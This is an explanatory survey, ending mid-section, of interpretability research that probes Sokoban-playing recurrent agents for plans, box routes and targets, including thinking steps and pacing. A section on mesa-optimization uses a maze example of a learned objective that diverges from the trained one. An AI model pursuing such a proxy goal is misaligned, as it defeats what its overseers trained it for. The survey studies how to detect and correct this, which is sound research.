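# Probing game-playing agents for plans, subgoals and targets

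## Probes, plans and the game agents under study

A neural network that plays a board game takes in a position and outputs a move. Its layers compute arrays of numbers, called activations, that people can't interpret just by looking at them. One way to study activations is to train a probe, a much smaller model that predicts some fact from them. Researchers have applied probes to networks that play Sokoban, chess and Go, in some cases to predict future events, such as where the network will move some steps later or over which squares it will push a box. The probes often succeed. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report a probe that predicts box pushes about 50 steps ahead.

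It is harder to say what that success shows. A network would carry traces of its future moves if it represented an end state and worked out a route to it, but also if it computed what its moves lead to without representing any end apart from the route. And some boards leave only one sensible way to play, so a probe could infer the future from any decent encoding of the position, whether or not the network had done the same.

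### Sokoban

Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent must push four boxes onto four marked squares, called targets, in a walled grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by stepping onto its square. The box moves one square in the same direction unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner is not a target, the level is lost, although the agent can keep moving until the time limit of roughly 120 steps. Sokoban is a popular test of planning because a push that looks like progress can ruin the level twenty moves later.

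During training, the agent receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The step penalty is 0.01 in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) and 0.1 in the version used by Taufeeque and colleagues. A 30-step solution, typical for the training levels, therefore scores 13.7 in the first version and 11 in the second.

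Discounting adds to the pressure for speed. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied a reward *n* steps ahead by 0.97 to the power *n*. The completion bonus is then worth about 4 points when it is 30 steps ahead, and one wasted step reduces it by about 0.12, twelve times the explicit step penalty. Training in Sokoban therefore favors getting boxes onto targets quickly, which matters when comparing a network's internal preferences with its reward.

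Guez and colleagues also released Boxoban, the collection of computer-generated levels that later studies have used. Its "unfiltered" part has 900,000 training levels. The "medium" part contains only levels that a small network failed to solve in ten attempts, and the "hard" part contains only levels that a stronger network also failed to solve. These labels reflect difficulty for networks of this kind, which may differ from difficulty for a person or a search program.

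### The network

Guez and colleagues built the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to test whether a network with no built-in planning mechanism could learn to plan by trial and error. The variant relevant here, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs them three times for every move.

For each move, the agent first runs the encoder, a couple of convolutional layers that turn the board into a grid of the same height and width, with 32 numbers, or channels, at each square. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position, so each square's new numbers depend only on its neighbourhood.

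The encoded board then goes to each of the three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a memory, the cell state, which it carries from one step to the next. A ConvLSTM keeps such a memory separately for every square. In the notation of Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a layer updates its memory $c$ and its output $h$ by

$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}}),$$

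where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Here $i$ is the candidate content, $j$ sets how much of it enters the memory, $f$ sets how much of the old memory survives, and $o$ scales the output. The layer computes all four from the encoded board, the output of the layer below and its own previous output, through filters that are three squares wide.

One pass through the three layers is a tick. If $s_{t-1}$ is the network's complete recurrent state after the previous move, $i_t$ the encoded board, and $f_\theta$ the three layers taken together, the computation for move $t$ is

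$$s_{t,0} = s_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t,n} = f_\theta(i_t, s_{t,n-1}) \ \text{ for } n = 1, 2, 3, \qquad s_t = s_{t,3}.$$

The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, so the network performs nine layers of computation in sequence before each move. A filter three squares wide carries information one square per layer. To spread information faster, the network also computes the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds them back to every square. The state persists between moves, so what the network has computed by move 4 is still available at move 5.

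After the third tick, fully connected layers take the top layer's output and the encoded board and produce a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value, which estimates the discounted future reward. Training adjusts the weights so that actions that turned out better than the value estimate become more likely.

For anyone who wants to probe the network, the important feature is the layout of its memory. The 32 numbers at row 3, column 5 of a layer belong to the square at row 3, column 5 of the board, so one can ask what the network represents *about that square*. (In the network that the Taufeeque group studied, the match is a little loose: some channels sit a square or two away from where they should, and the group had to correct for it.)

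Two groups trained the DRC(3,3) networks used for most of the Sokoban results, one around Thomas Bush at Cambridge and one at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley. Their setups differ in easily overlooked ways.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the network sees | 8×8 squares, each with a symbolic code for one of seven states (wall, empty target, box on target and so on) | 10×10 image, one coloured pixel per square; the outer ring is always wall |
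| Actions | four directions, or stay put | four directions |
| Reward per step | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| Training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |

The playable area is 8×8 in both cases. The step penalty and the missing "stay put" action probably matter more than the picture format, because an agent in the FAR.AI setup that needs time can only get it by moving, and each step carries ten times the penalty.

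### With and without a model

The DRC is a model-free agent. It has no explicit model of its environment, meaning a component that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. It also has no explicit search procedure, so it would have to learn anything like planning. Model-based agents have an explicit model and run a planning procedure on it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses the exact rules of the game as its model, while its successor MuZero learns one. Both choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a planning procedure their designers built in. It tries out continuations, estimates how good the resulting positions are and uses those estimates to evaluate the moves available from the current position.

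Chess is an intermediate case. Programs in the AlphaZero style combine a network with a tree search, but the network can also be used alone by playing the move to which its policy assigns the highest probability. The network then makes a single pass through its layers for each move, so any look-ahead to the opponent's reply must happen within those layers. Bush and colleagues mention work by Erik Jenner and others (2024) that found evidence of look-ahead inside a chess network.

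The two families are less distinct than their names suggest. In *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of his group's work, Bush argues that the DRC's square-by-square memory does enough to serve as a world model because it lets the agent lay out possible actions and predict where the boxes will end up, although it never simulates the full game.

### What a probe computes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a tool for seeing what the individual layers of a network contribute. The arithmetic is short. Let $g$ be the vector of 32 activations at one square. For each possible answer $k$ the probe has a weight vector $w_k$, and it computes a score

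$$l_k = w_k \cdot g.$$

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. With five possible answers, it has 160 weights. It is deliberately small because a large probe could learn to solve the puzzle by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

To make the training labels, researchers record the agent's activations at every step and, once the episode is over, label each square with what happened there. Bush and colleagues use two labels. A square's box-push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and its agent-approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either label is NEVER if no such move follows.

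Suppose the agent pushes a box two squares to the right and then one square down, onto a target. The box's starting square and the next square are labeled RIGHT, and the square after that is labeled DOWN. The target square is labeled NEVER, the same as a wall or a floor square that no box ever touches. Following the labels shows where the box will stop, but no label marks a square as the box's destination. A probe could therefore predict box-push directions perfectly without identifying a representation of the target as a target.

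Since most squares on most boards are NEVER, plain accuracy flatters a probe. On a board of 64 squares where the agent will push boxes off ten, a probe that always answers NEVER is right 84% of the time. Researchers therefore report macro F1. For each class one takes the precision (of the squares that the probe labels UP, the share that really are UP) and the recall (of the squares that really are UP, the share that the probe finds), and combines them as

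$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. The lazy probe scores 0.92 for NEVER and zero for each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is 0.18.

A probe's score should also be compared with a baseline. Bush and colleagues train the same kind of probe on the raw board as an observation baseline. With a three-by-three view of squares, it scores 0.97 on NEVER and between 0.40 and 0.42 on each direction, for an average of 0.52. A linear probe can predict box pushes this well from a square's immediate surroundings, without the network. Only the part of an activation probe's score above this baseline might reflect something the network computed.

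Even when a probe succeeds by a large margin, that doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov's critical review of the method in language processing, explains that the network learns its task first, the probe is then trained on frozen activations, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the network uses the decoded information. A standard example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only to continue lists of Othello moves. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Li and colleagues decoded the full board from its activations in 2023, but they used nonlinear probes, which may have computed the board themselves. Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe is enough if the pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A different experiment ties the decoded board to the model's behaviour,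 because when the researchers edited the board inside the network, its moves became legal for the edited board.

A linear probe can also be used to intervene on the network and test whether it uses the direction the probe has learned. Adding the weight vector $w_k$ to the activations at a square raises the probe's score for class $k$ there by $\|w_k\|^2$. If $k$ is RIGHT and the network relies on the same direction, the agent should now push the box to the right. If only the probe is sensitive to that direction, the decoded arrow will change but the agent's play will not. A change in behaviour is evidence only if it is the *predicted* change, because Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong edits can destabilise their network and produce random moves.

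### Plan, search and target

The literature has no single test for planning. Guez and colleagues judged it by behaviour, looking for an agent that copes with a vast variety of layouts, learns from little data and does better when it gets more computation. Bush and colleagues examine what happens inside the agent. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Probes test whether the agent forms plans, and interventions test whether those plans influence its actions. Evaluation is the hardest of the three to establish, and for this Bush and colleagues rely mainly on examples in which the decoded route runs into a problem and then changes.

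Taufeeque and colleagues draw a sharper line, between having a plan and searching for one. A plan is again a sequence of future actions. It is *causally represented* if a simple model $m$, such as a logistic regression, can extract it from the network's current state $z_t$. For a later board state $s_k$, the model must predict the action that the agent will take there,

$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k),$$

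and this must still hold after someone modifies $z_t$: the agent then has to follow the altered plan. The formula takes the later board as given. So the plan need not be a timed list of moves, and can be closer to a set of standing instructions (if a box is on this square, it goes right). Search demands more. The agent has to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. An agent can thus have a causally represented plan and no search, which is where Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively place their own network.

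Look-ahead falls between these notions. It means computing the consequences of future moves to choose the present one. An agent can do this along a single line of play, without comparing alternatives.

None of these definitions includes the plan's purpose. Older work in artificial intelligence did include it, treating planning as the search for actions that lead from the current state to a goal state. It helps to use separate terms for the parts of a plan and its purpose. The *route* is the squares and directions along which the agent or a box will move. The *target* is the end state the route leads to, which in Sokoban is the marked square where a box must come to rest. A *subgoal* is an intermediate result on the way to the target, such as placing a particular box next. The *objective* is what the agent's choices are selected to bring about, as distinct from what the agent predicts will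 happen.

### Three readings of a decodable future

If a probe recovers a box's route well before the agent starts to push it, the least impressive explanation is that the route is obvious from the board. For example, when one box stands in a corridor with one target at the end, any competent player would push it the same way. The observation baseline only partly guards against this. A trained network re-encodes the board in features that are easier to use than raw squares, such as distance to the nearest wall, and a probe may be able to work out the route from those features even though the network never does. Belinkov reviews experiments in which probes extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights.

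The network may instead look ahead. It would then compute where its moves will take the boxes, and the route would be decodable because the network uses it to choose its current move. Unlike the first reading, this one predicts that editing the route should change the play and that the decoded route should improve with extra computation on an unchanged board.

The third reading is that the network represents an end state and the route is a means to reach it. Unlike mere look-ahead, this implies that the target should tend to stay fixed when the route is blocked. For example, a box might have two targets in reach, at the ends of two corridors, with the decoded arrows running down the left one. If a wall then blocks the left corridor, a network that has assigned the box to the left target should look for another way there, even a longer one. A network that extends paths outward from the box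 and follows whichever connects first should switch to the right target. The test is not clean, since a sensible player might also reassign the box. But decoding the original arrows more accurately could not distinguish the two networks, because both produce the same arrows.

The targets are visible on the board, so a probe that finds where they are has only found part of the input. Supporting the claim would require more specific evidence, such as a representation of which target a given box is for and a demonstration that changing that representation redirects the route.

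### Why the difference matters

The distinction matters outside puzzles because of an argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone does not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but the person who designed it did the optimizing. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded, as long as it led to good performance on the training examples.

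A toy example is an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent may navigate just as skillfully but go to a red object instead of a door.

Suppose a probe decodes this agent's whole path from the start of each training maze. The path ends at the door and would be the same if the agent were after redness, so even perfect route prediction would not answer Hubinger and colleagues' question of which objective the agent has. Answering it requires either a situation in which the two objectives lead to different places or a way to find the objective itself in the network. Taufeeque and colleagues study Sokoban partly because they hope that directly identifying a model's goal will make it possible to monitor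 and correct unintended goals.

Researchers dispute whether a Sokoban network has an objective in this sense. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that their network does not carry out the explicit search that the definition of a mesa-optimizer requires, but in 2025 they called it a mesa-optimizer. The definition is also open to question, because Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

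## Agents that play better when given time to think

The first evidence that a model-free agent might plan came from how it played, not from its internals. Guez and colleagues objected to definitions of planning that require an agent to run a model of its world. They thought it would be arbitrary to deny that a network trained to imitate a planning program almost perfectly was planning, only because of how it arrived at its moves. So they relied on the three behavioural signs described above.

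### The comparison with other networks

DRC(3,3) and six other networks were trained on the unfiltered Sokoban levels and tested on new levels. Three of the six had something like planning built into their structure. I2A simulates possible futures with a learned model, VIN spreads estimated values from square to square, and ATreeC arranges its computation as a tree of future states. The other three were general-purpose networks, namely a large ResNet (a deep convolutional network without memory), a smaller convolutional network (CNN), and a plain LSTM, whose memory has no spatial layout.

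| Network | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| Plain LSTM | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

The I2A figure is probably a little unfair. Its designers had reported 90%, and Guez and colleagues attribute the gap to training differences, including that they did not pretrain I2A's model.

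The last column is weak evidence of planning, because the ResNet and the CNN carry nothing over from one move to the next and still solve more than 90% of unseen levels. The DRC's clearer advantage was in how fast it learned and how well it generalized. With the training set cut to 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, did 33.5 points worse. Both networks had trained on levels with four boxes. On levels with seven, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5% and DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5%.

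Repeating the same layers was not essential for good play. A DRC with nine different layers, each run once per move, learned more slowly at first but overtook DRC(3,3) on medium levels, solving 94% of them against 91.5%. It also solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes. An explicit tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of the hard levels but took ten hours.

Of the three signs, the ability to use extra time is the most specific to planning. Guez and colleagues took networks already trained on unfiltered levels and cancelled the agent's first few actions, up to ten. At each cancelled step, the agent sees the same board again, and DRC(3,3) runs its recurrent layers for another three ticks. Later papers call these thinking steps. With them, the DRC networks solved about 5% more medium levels, averaged over five networks that each played the same 5,000 levels. The weights had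 not changed and the agent had received no new information, so the gain must have come from the additional computation. The group concluded that the network works out its strategy over several identical steps, as a planning algorithm would.

A plain LSTM showed no such gain, so not every recurrent network benefits from a pause. But this control is limited, because the tested LSTM had one layer and one tick, and even the larger LSTM in the table was a much weaker player than the DRC. The tested LSTM may have had no useful computation to continue.

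### What the extra steps change

Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the networks and reproduced the effect. Six thinking steps raised their DRC(3,3)'s success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. In levels that the agent solves with six thinking steps but not without them, the agent without them pushes its first box onto a target about four steps too early, much earlier than it does on average.

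In one example, the agent without thinking steps starts by pushing a box one square to the right. When it then tries to push a second box to its target, it blocks the path of a third and can no longer solve the level. With six thinking steps, it places the second box first, which leaves room for the others. Thinking steps do not always help, though. In another level, they led the agent to place the boxes in a worse order, so it had to walk back across the board.

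Levels that need more thinking steps also tend to have longer optimal solutions. This would fit a search, so Taufeeque and colleagues compared the network with A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly expands the most promising position found so far. Their version judged a position by summing each box's distance to its nearest target. If the DRC worked in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A\* expands more positions. They found no such relationship, which is one reason they doubt that their network searches.

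This is evidence against only one kind of search. The number of positions A\* expands depends heavily on how it estimates distance, and this estimate ignores walls and allows several boxes to be assigned to the same target. A level can be very hard for A\* just because the estimate is poor. The group acknowledges that the network may search with a different heuristic.

Tests on hand-designed levels, some of them larger than the training boards, are harder to reconcile with the idea that the network is searching. For these tests, the group replaced the network's final layers with simple probes so that it could handle boards of any size. The network needed 128 thinking steps to solve one level. It could solve another with up to 16 steps, but failed with 32 or more. A search that kept the best plan it had found would not lose a solution by running longer. Long pauses may push the network's recurrent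 state outside the range it was trained to handle.

### Pacing

The FAR.AI network also takes extra time on its own. It sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Each step lowers the reward by 0.1, so training should have eliminated pacing unless it helped the agent.

By a rough calculation, a two-step loop, one square out and back, at the start of a 30-step solution loses the agent about 0.2 in step penalties. The delay also takes about 0.24 off the discounted completion bonus, which is worth about 4 at that distance. Counting only these terms, the loop is worthwhile if it raises the agent's chance of completing the level by at least about 11 percentage points. That is plausible in levels where one hasty push makes them unsolvable, and much less so in easy ones.

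The group recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, after merging the ones that overlapped. Most begin within the first five steps of a level, when a bad push does the most damage and the network has had the least time to compute. Six forced thinking steps at the start remove about 75% of these early cycles. In a more direct test, the group waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle, then held it still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves it had previously made after the cycle, for 30 steps or more. The median solution in the training levels is 30 steps long. In those cases, the cycle seems only to have given the network more time to compute.

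The most convincing test changed the training itself. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks for 800 million steps with a fifth action, doing nothing, and varied its penalty between 0.05 and 0.1 while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. The lower the penalty for doing nothing, the more often the agents did it, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant. If the cycles were just clumsy play, a lower penalty for standing still should not have affected them much. The agents seem to delay by about the same amount whatever the penalty, and to replace cycles with standing still when that is penalized less.

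However, the retrained networks were not equally good, solving between 60% and 70% of medium levels. The group describes their performance as similar, but the ten-point difference is about twice the benefit from thinking steps, so the networks may have differed in more than how they stalled.

The group also used probes to decode the network's planned box pushes and scored how well these predicted what the agent then did. At the start of a cycle in the hard levels, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51%, against 68% at moments matched by time step when the agent was not cycling. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 otherwise. The low starting score fits the idea that the agent paces when its plan is poor. The faster improvement is harder to interpret, because the moments were not also matched by score and a worse plan has more room to improve.

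Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the cycles deliberate. Their results support this if it means that training favoured the behaviour because it gives the network time. There is little sign that the network represents that it is stalling. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 score of 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. Some cycles probably have another cause. In a level with one box and two equally good paths, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. The network may have switched plans partway rather than paced to gain time.

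### Search or better heuristics

These results show that the network's choices improve with computation, but not what it computes. Bush and colleagues raised the possibility that the DRC's apparent planning comes from complex learned heuristics, and tests with extra thinking steps cannot easily rule this out. The network's memory is blank at the start of a level, and most of its filters carry information only one square per layer. A player that relied only on learned heuristics, such as not blocking corridors or leaving certain boxes until last, would therefore also need several ticks to locate the corridors and boxes. It would play better after a pause even if it never predicted the result of a move.

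Bush and colleagues built levels to challenge this explanation. In each, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. The obvious first move is to push the near box onto the near target, which earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent has to push the box out of the way instead. The researchers made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths: 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. To solve at least half the levels at each length, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively.

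The further away the reason for not making the tempting move, the more computation the agent needs before it avoids that move. We would expect this if the network traced a path back from the far box to the entrance. It is the strongest behavioural evidence for look-ahead because it connects the amount of computation to the distance of a specific consequence. But the same pattern could arise if a signal that something remains to be done in the corridor spread along it at a fixed speed and discouraged the agent from closing it. That would be a kind of look-ahead, though a minimal one. Solve rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show what passes along the corridor.

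### How the benefit appears during training

Bush and colleagues tested whether their agent's gains from thinking time developed alongside the plans that probes could decode from its network. They saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, a fifth of the total. For each copy, they trained new probes to predict the agent's movements and box pushes, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures rose together. Thinking steps gave little benefit at first, and reliable gains came only once the probes predicted the agent's future moves well. The researchers also measured how much the decoded plans improved over the 15 ticks of thinking time. The copies whose plans improved most also solved more levels with the extra time.

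The timing agrees with FAR.AI's results, where most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit grew slightly until about 200 million steps, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network gradually learned when to take its time, which would make a forced pause less helpful.

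The correlation is still weaker evidence than it looks. Many abilities emerge early in training, and any two of them will be correlated across copies of the agent from different points in training. The probe score also depends on the agent's behaviour, not just its representations, because the labels are whatever that copy of the agent goes on to do. A beginner wanders about, so its future moves are hard to predict from anything, including its own activations. As the agent becomes competent, its moves become more regular and easier for the probe to predict, even if the network's way of representing the future hasn't changed. The second comparison is less affected by this problem because it measures improvement within a single copy of the agent.

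A plan can be decoded even from an agent that cannot use extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which keeps no memory between moves and so gains nothing from seeing the same board twice. Their probe for its future box pushes had an F1 score of 84.5% on medium levels, close to the 86.4% for the DRC on hard levels.

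## Decoding box pushes and agent routes in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues label each square with the next box push off it and the agent's next step onto it.

### A small board worked by hand

Take a board three squares wide and four squares high, with walls all round it. The columns are A, B and C from left to right, and the rows are 1 to 4 from top to bottom. The agent stands on A3. There is a box on B3, with a target next to it on C3, and another box on B2, with a target two squares below it on B4. The box on B2 cannot go first because the one on B3 is in its way. The agent solves the level in seven moves:

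1. right, pushing the box on B3 onto the target on C3
2. left, back to A3
3. up to A2
4. up to A1
5. right to B1
6. down, pushing the other box from B2 to B3
7. down again, pushing it onto the target on B4

The table gives the labels of all twelve squares before the agent has moved and after its first move.

| Square | Box-push direction, at the start | Box-push direction, after move 1 | Agent-approach direction, at the start | Agent-approach direction, after move 1 |
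|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | RIGHT | DOWN | from the left | from above |
| B2 | DOWN | DOWN | from above | from above |
| B1 | NEVER | NEVER | from the left | from the left |
| A1 | NEVER | NEVER | from below | from below |
| A2 | NEVER | NEVER | from below | from below |
| A3 | NEVER | NEVER | from the right | from the right |
| A4, B4, C1, C2, C3, C4 | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER |

Only the labels of B3 change. At the start, the next box to leave B3 goes right. Once it has gone, the next to leave is the other box, which goes down, and the agent's next visit to B3 is at move 7, when it arrives from above.

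Each label covers only the next event at a square, and neither identifies the box, so the labels can be misleading when the routes of two boxes cross. At the start, the arrows lead from B2 down to B3 and then right to C3, although the box on B2 will end up on B4. A probe that reproduced these labels perfectly would suggest the wrong target for that box until the other box was out of the way.

The table describes the agent-approach directions in words because the paper's definition is slightly ambiguous. Bush and colleagues label a square LEFT if the agent steps onto it from the left, but they also write that the classes correspond to the agent's movement directions, which would make the same step RIGHT. Switching between the two readings only swaps the names of opposite classes, so the probe scores would be the same.

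These labels depend on the agent's behavior as well as the board. If the agent had paced before its first push, several agent-approach labels would be different. If it had pushed a box into a corner, the labels would record the mistake and whatever the agent did afterwards until time ran out. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied solves 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels, though, so predicting its play on ordinary levels usually means predicting a solution.

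### The probes and their scores

Bush and colleagues read the cell state after the last tick of each move and trained separate probes for each layer, in two sizes. The smaller probe takes a single square as input and has 160 weights, while the larger takes a three-by-three patch around the square and has 1,440. Each probe uses the same weights everywhere on the board, so it cannot learn anything that holds only at one position.

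The training data came from 3,000 episodes on unfiltered levels, and the test data from 1,000 episodes on levels that the agent had not trained on. The training set has about 106,600 board states of 64 squares each, or 6.8 million labelled squares. The probes have so few weights that overfitting is unlikely, although squares from the same episode are far from independent. The researchers trained each probe from five random starting points, and the F1 scores barely differed. But all five versions read the same trained agent, so the small spread doesn't show how much the results would vary between agents.

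Averaging the F1 scores that Bush and colleagues report for the five classes gives these macro F1 scores:

| Label and probe size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-push direction, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box-push direction, 3×3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Agent-approach direction, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent-approach direction, 3×3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

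Widening the probe's input from one square to a three-by-three patch raises its score by between 0.01 and 0.08, while the observation baseline for box pushes rises from 0.25 to 0.52. Patches of five by five and seven by seven squares brought little further improvement. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores what will happen at a square mostly at that square, since otherwise a one-square probe should do much worse than a nine-square one.

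However, for box pushes in layers 1 and 3, the patch cuts the gap to a perfect score by about half. The one-square F1 scores in these layers also vary by direction, with 0.90 for LEFT and 0.80 for UP in layer 1, and 0.81 for LEFT and 0.88 for UP in layer 3. With the patch, all four directions score between 0.92 and 0.93 in both layers. This would make sense if some layers stored some directions one square away from the squares they describe, as happens in the FAR.AI network.

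Probes can decode both labels from all three layers, so Bush and colleagues suggest that the network refines a single plan from layer to layer. The scores only partly support this, because box pushes are easiest to decode from the middle layer, at least with the one-square probe.

The agent's own movements are harder to decode than box pushes in every layer. When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded plans on the boards, most of the mistakes in the agent's route were in the parts where it walks without pushing a box. We would expect this, because an agent crossing an open room often has many equally short paths, and the network gains little by choosing one early. They think the network mainly plans the box routes and adds the agent's steps where it needs them.

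A probe can score well on individual squares and still get a route wrong. In layer 2, the one-square probe finds about 92% of the squares where a push in a given direction will happen. If its errors were independent, it would get every arrow of a ten-square route right about 43% of the time. The true figure may be higher because the errors probably cluster, since a box that goes to an unexpected target makes many arrows wrong at once. Bush and colleagues find that the decoded plans often contain flaws, such as a missing arrow in the middle of an otherwise correct route.

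### Would other labels work as well?

Probes can only detect what researchers label, so Bush and colleagues also tried alternative labels. One recorded whether the agent would push a box off a square (or step onto it), but not the direction. If the network represented only which squares mattered, this label should have been much easier to decode. It was only slightly easier, so the network seems to encode directions.

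They also reversed the labels to describe how the agent leaves a square and how a box arrives on it. One-square probes did moderately worse on the reversed agent label and slightly worse on the reversed box label. The original labels follow the game's mechanics more closely, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square.

The most informative alternative was the agent's action a fixed number of moves ahead, from one to ten. The probes for this read a layer's whole cell state and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the one-square probes. Even so, they did only slightly better than the same probes on the raw board. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores its plan as something closer to a map with arrows on it than a list such as "left, left, up, right". The order in which the agent will follow the arrows is often unclear from the map, which may be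 why these probes recovered only part of the action sequence.

### Replication on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own DRC(3,3), using the hard levels. Their probes take 192 numbers per square, which are the memory and output of all three layers. The F1 score was 86.4 out of 100 for box directions and 72.3 for agent directions. Their agent label is the direction in which the agent next *leaves* a square. This is one of the reversed labels that Bush and colleagues had found harder to decode, which partly explains the lower agent score.

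The score of 86.4 isn't directly comparable with the 0.93 that Bush and colleagues obtained, because the networks, levels and probe inputs all differ. Taufeeque and colleagues also left out the first five steps of every episode because the plan is still forming then. That should make the task easier, while their hard levels should make it more difficult. They argue that hard levels are the better test because an agent can't solve them greedily. Bush and colleagues' probe scores come from ordinary Boxoban levels, mostly easier ones, and not from simple toy levels as Taufeeque and colleagues say. Bush and colleagues did use toy levels when they edited the agent's plans. A linear probe can also decode box routes from the replication's agent, which was trained for eight times as long under a harsher step penalty.

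### How the arrows appear

The scores above are averages over whole episodes. To see how plans form, Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows after each tick or each move at the start of a level. They designed the levels to make the plans easy to see, and they show five examples of each pattern. They describe this evidence as qualitative, and it shows that the patterns occur but not how often they do.

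In the corridor levels, decoding can show what information passes along the corridor, which solve rates could not. In the longest corridors, 14 squares, the decoded agent route initially leads straight into the box at the entrance, which would block the corridor. During the thinking steps, a path of arrows grows backwards from the box at the far end. When it reaches the target at the entrance, the decoded route changes so that the agent pushes the near box out of the way. The arrows have directions and join into a path the agent can walk, so the network passes along more than a general signal that something remains to be done. The pictures show that the path arrives before the route changes, but not that its arrival causes the change.

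Arrows for box routes often appear next to a box and extend towards a target, or appear next to a target and extend back towards a box. In one level, a route grows from the box in the bottom right until it meets another piece that has grown back from the target in the top right. Several routes can also grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues call this parallelized bidirectional search, since bidirectional search means working from the start and the goal at once. They attribute the parallel growth to convolutions, which update all squares together, whereas a standard planning algorithm extends one position at a time.

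Growth from both ends is weaker evidence of search than it may seem. The network's filters mostly pass information from one square to its neighbours, so almost any computation that connects boxes with targets would start at one or the other and spread. The examples where the network abandons a route are better evidence.

In one of these, the first route takes a box down into a corridor to the nearest target. The route is short, but pushing the box there would cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the following ticks, the arrows change to a longer route that leaves the corridor open. In another level, the decoded routes of two boxes lead to the same target for the first three ticks. One of the boxes can reach only that target, and by the fifth tick the other box has a route to a different one. Bush and colleagues infer that the network has learned that a target can hold only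 one box.

They also added a wall during play to block the route that the network had planned. In all five examples, the arrows changed to another route, and in at least four the new route led to the same target. The network may have assigned the box to that target, or keeping the target may just have been the easiest repair, since the levels have as many targets as boxes and sending one box elsewhere would usually mean rerouting another. When the researchers instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows switched to it in three examples and didn't change in two. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops working on them.

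Taufeeque and colleagues also saw their network revise routes. In one level, the decoded plan first moved a box down and right, but later changed. They took this as some evidence that the network considers several plans, but found no sign that it holds competing plans at the same time or compares their values. This does not contradict Bush and colleagues, whose "parallel" plans are mostly routes for different boxes within one overall solution. An agent can extend four such routes at once without comparing alternatives for the same box.

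### Improvement over 15 ticks

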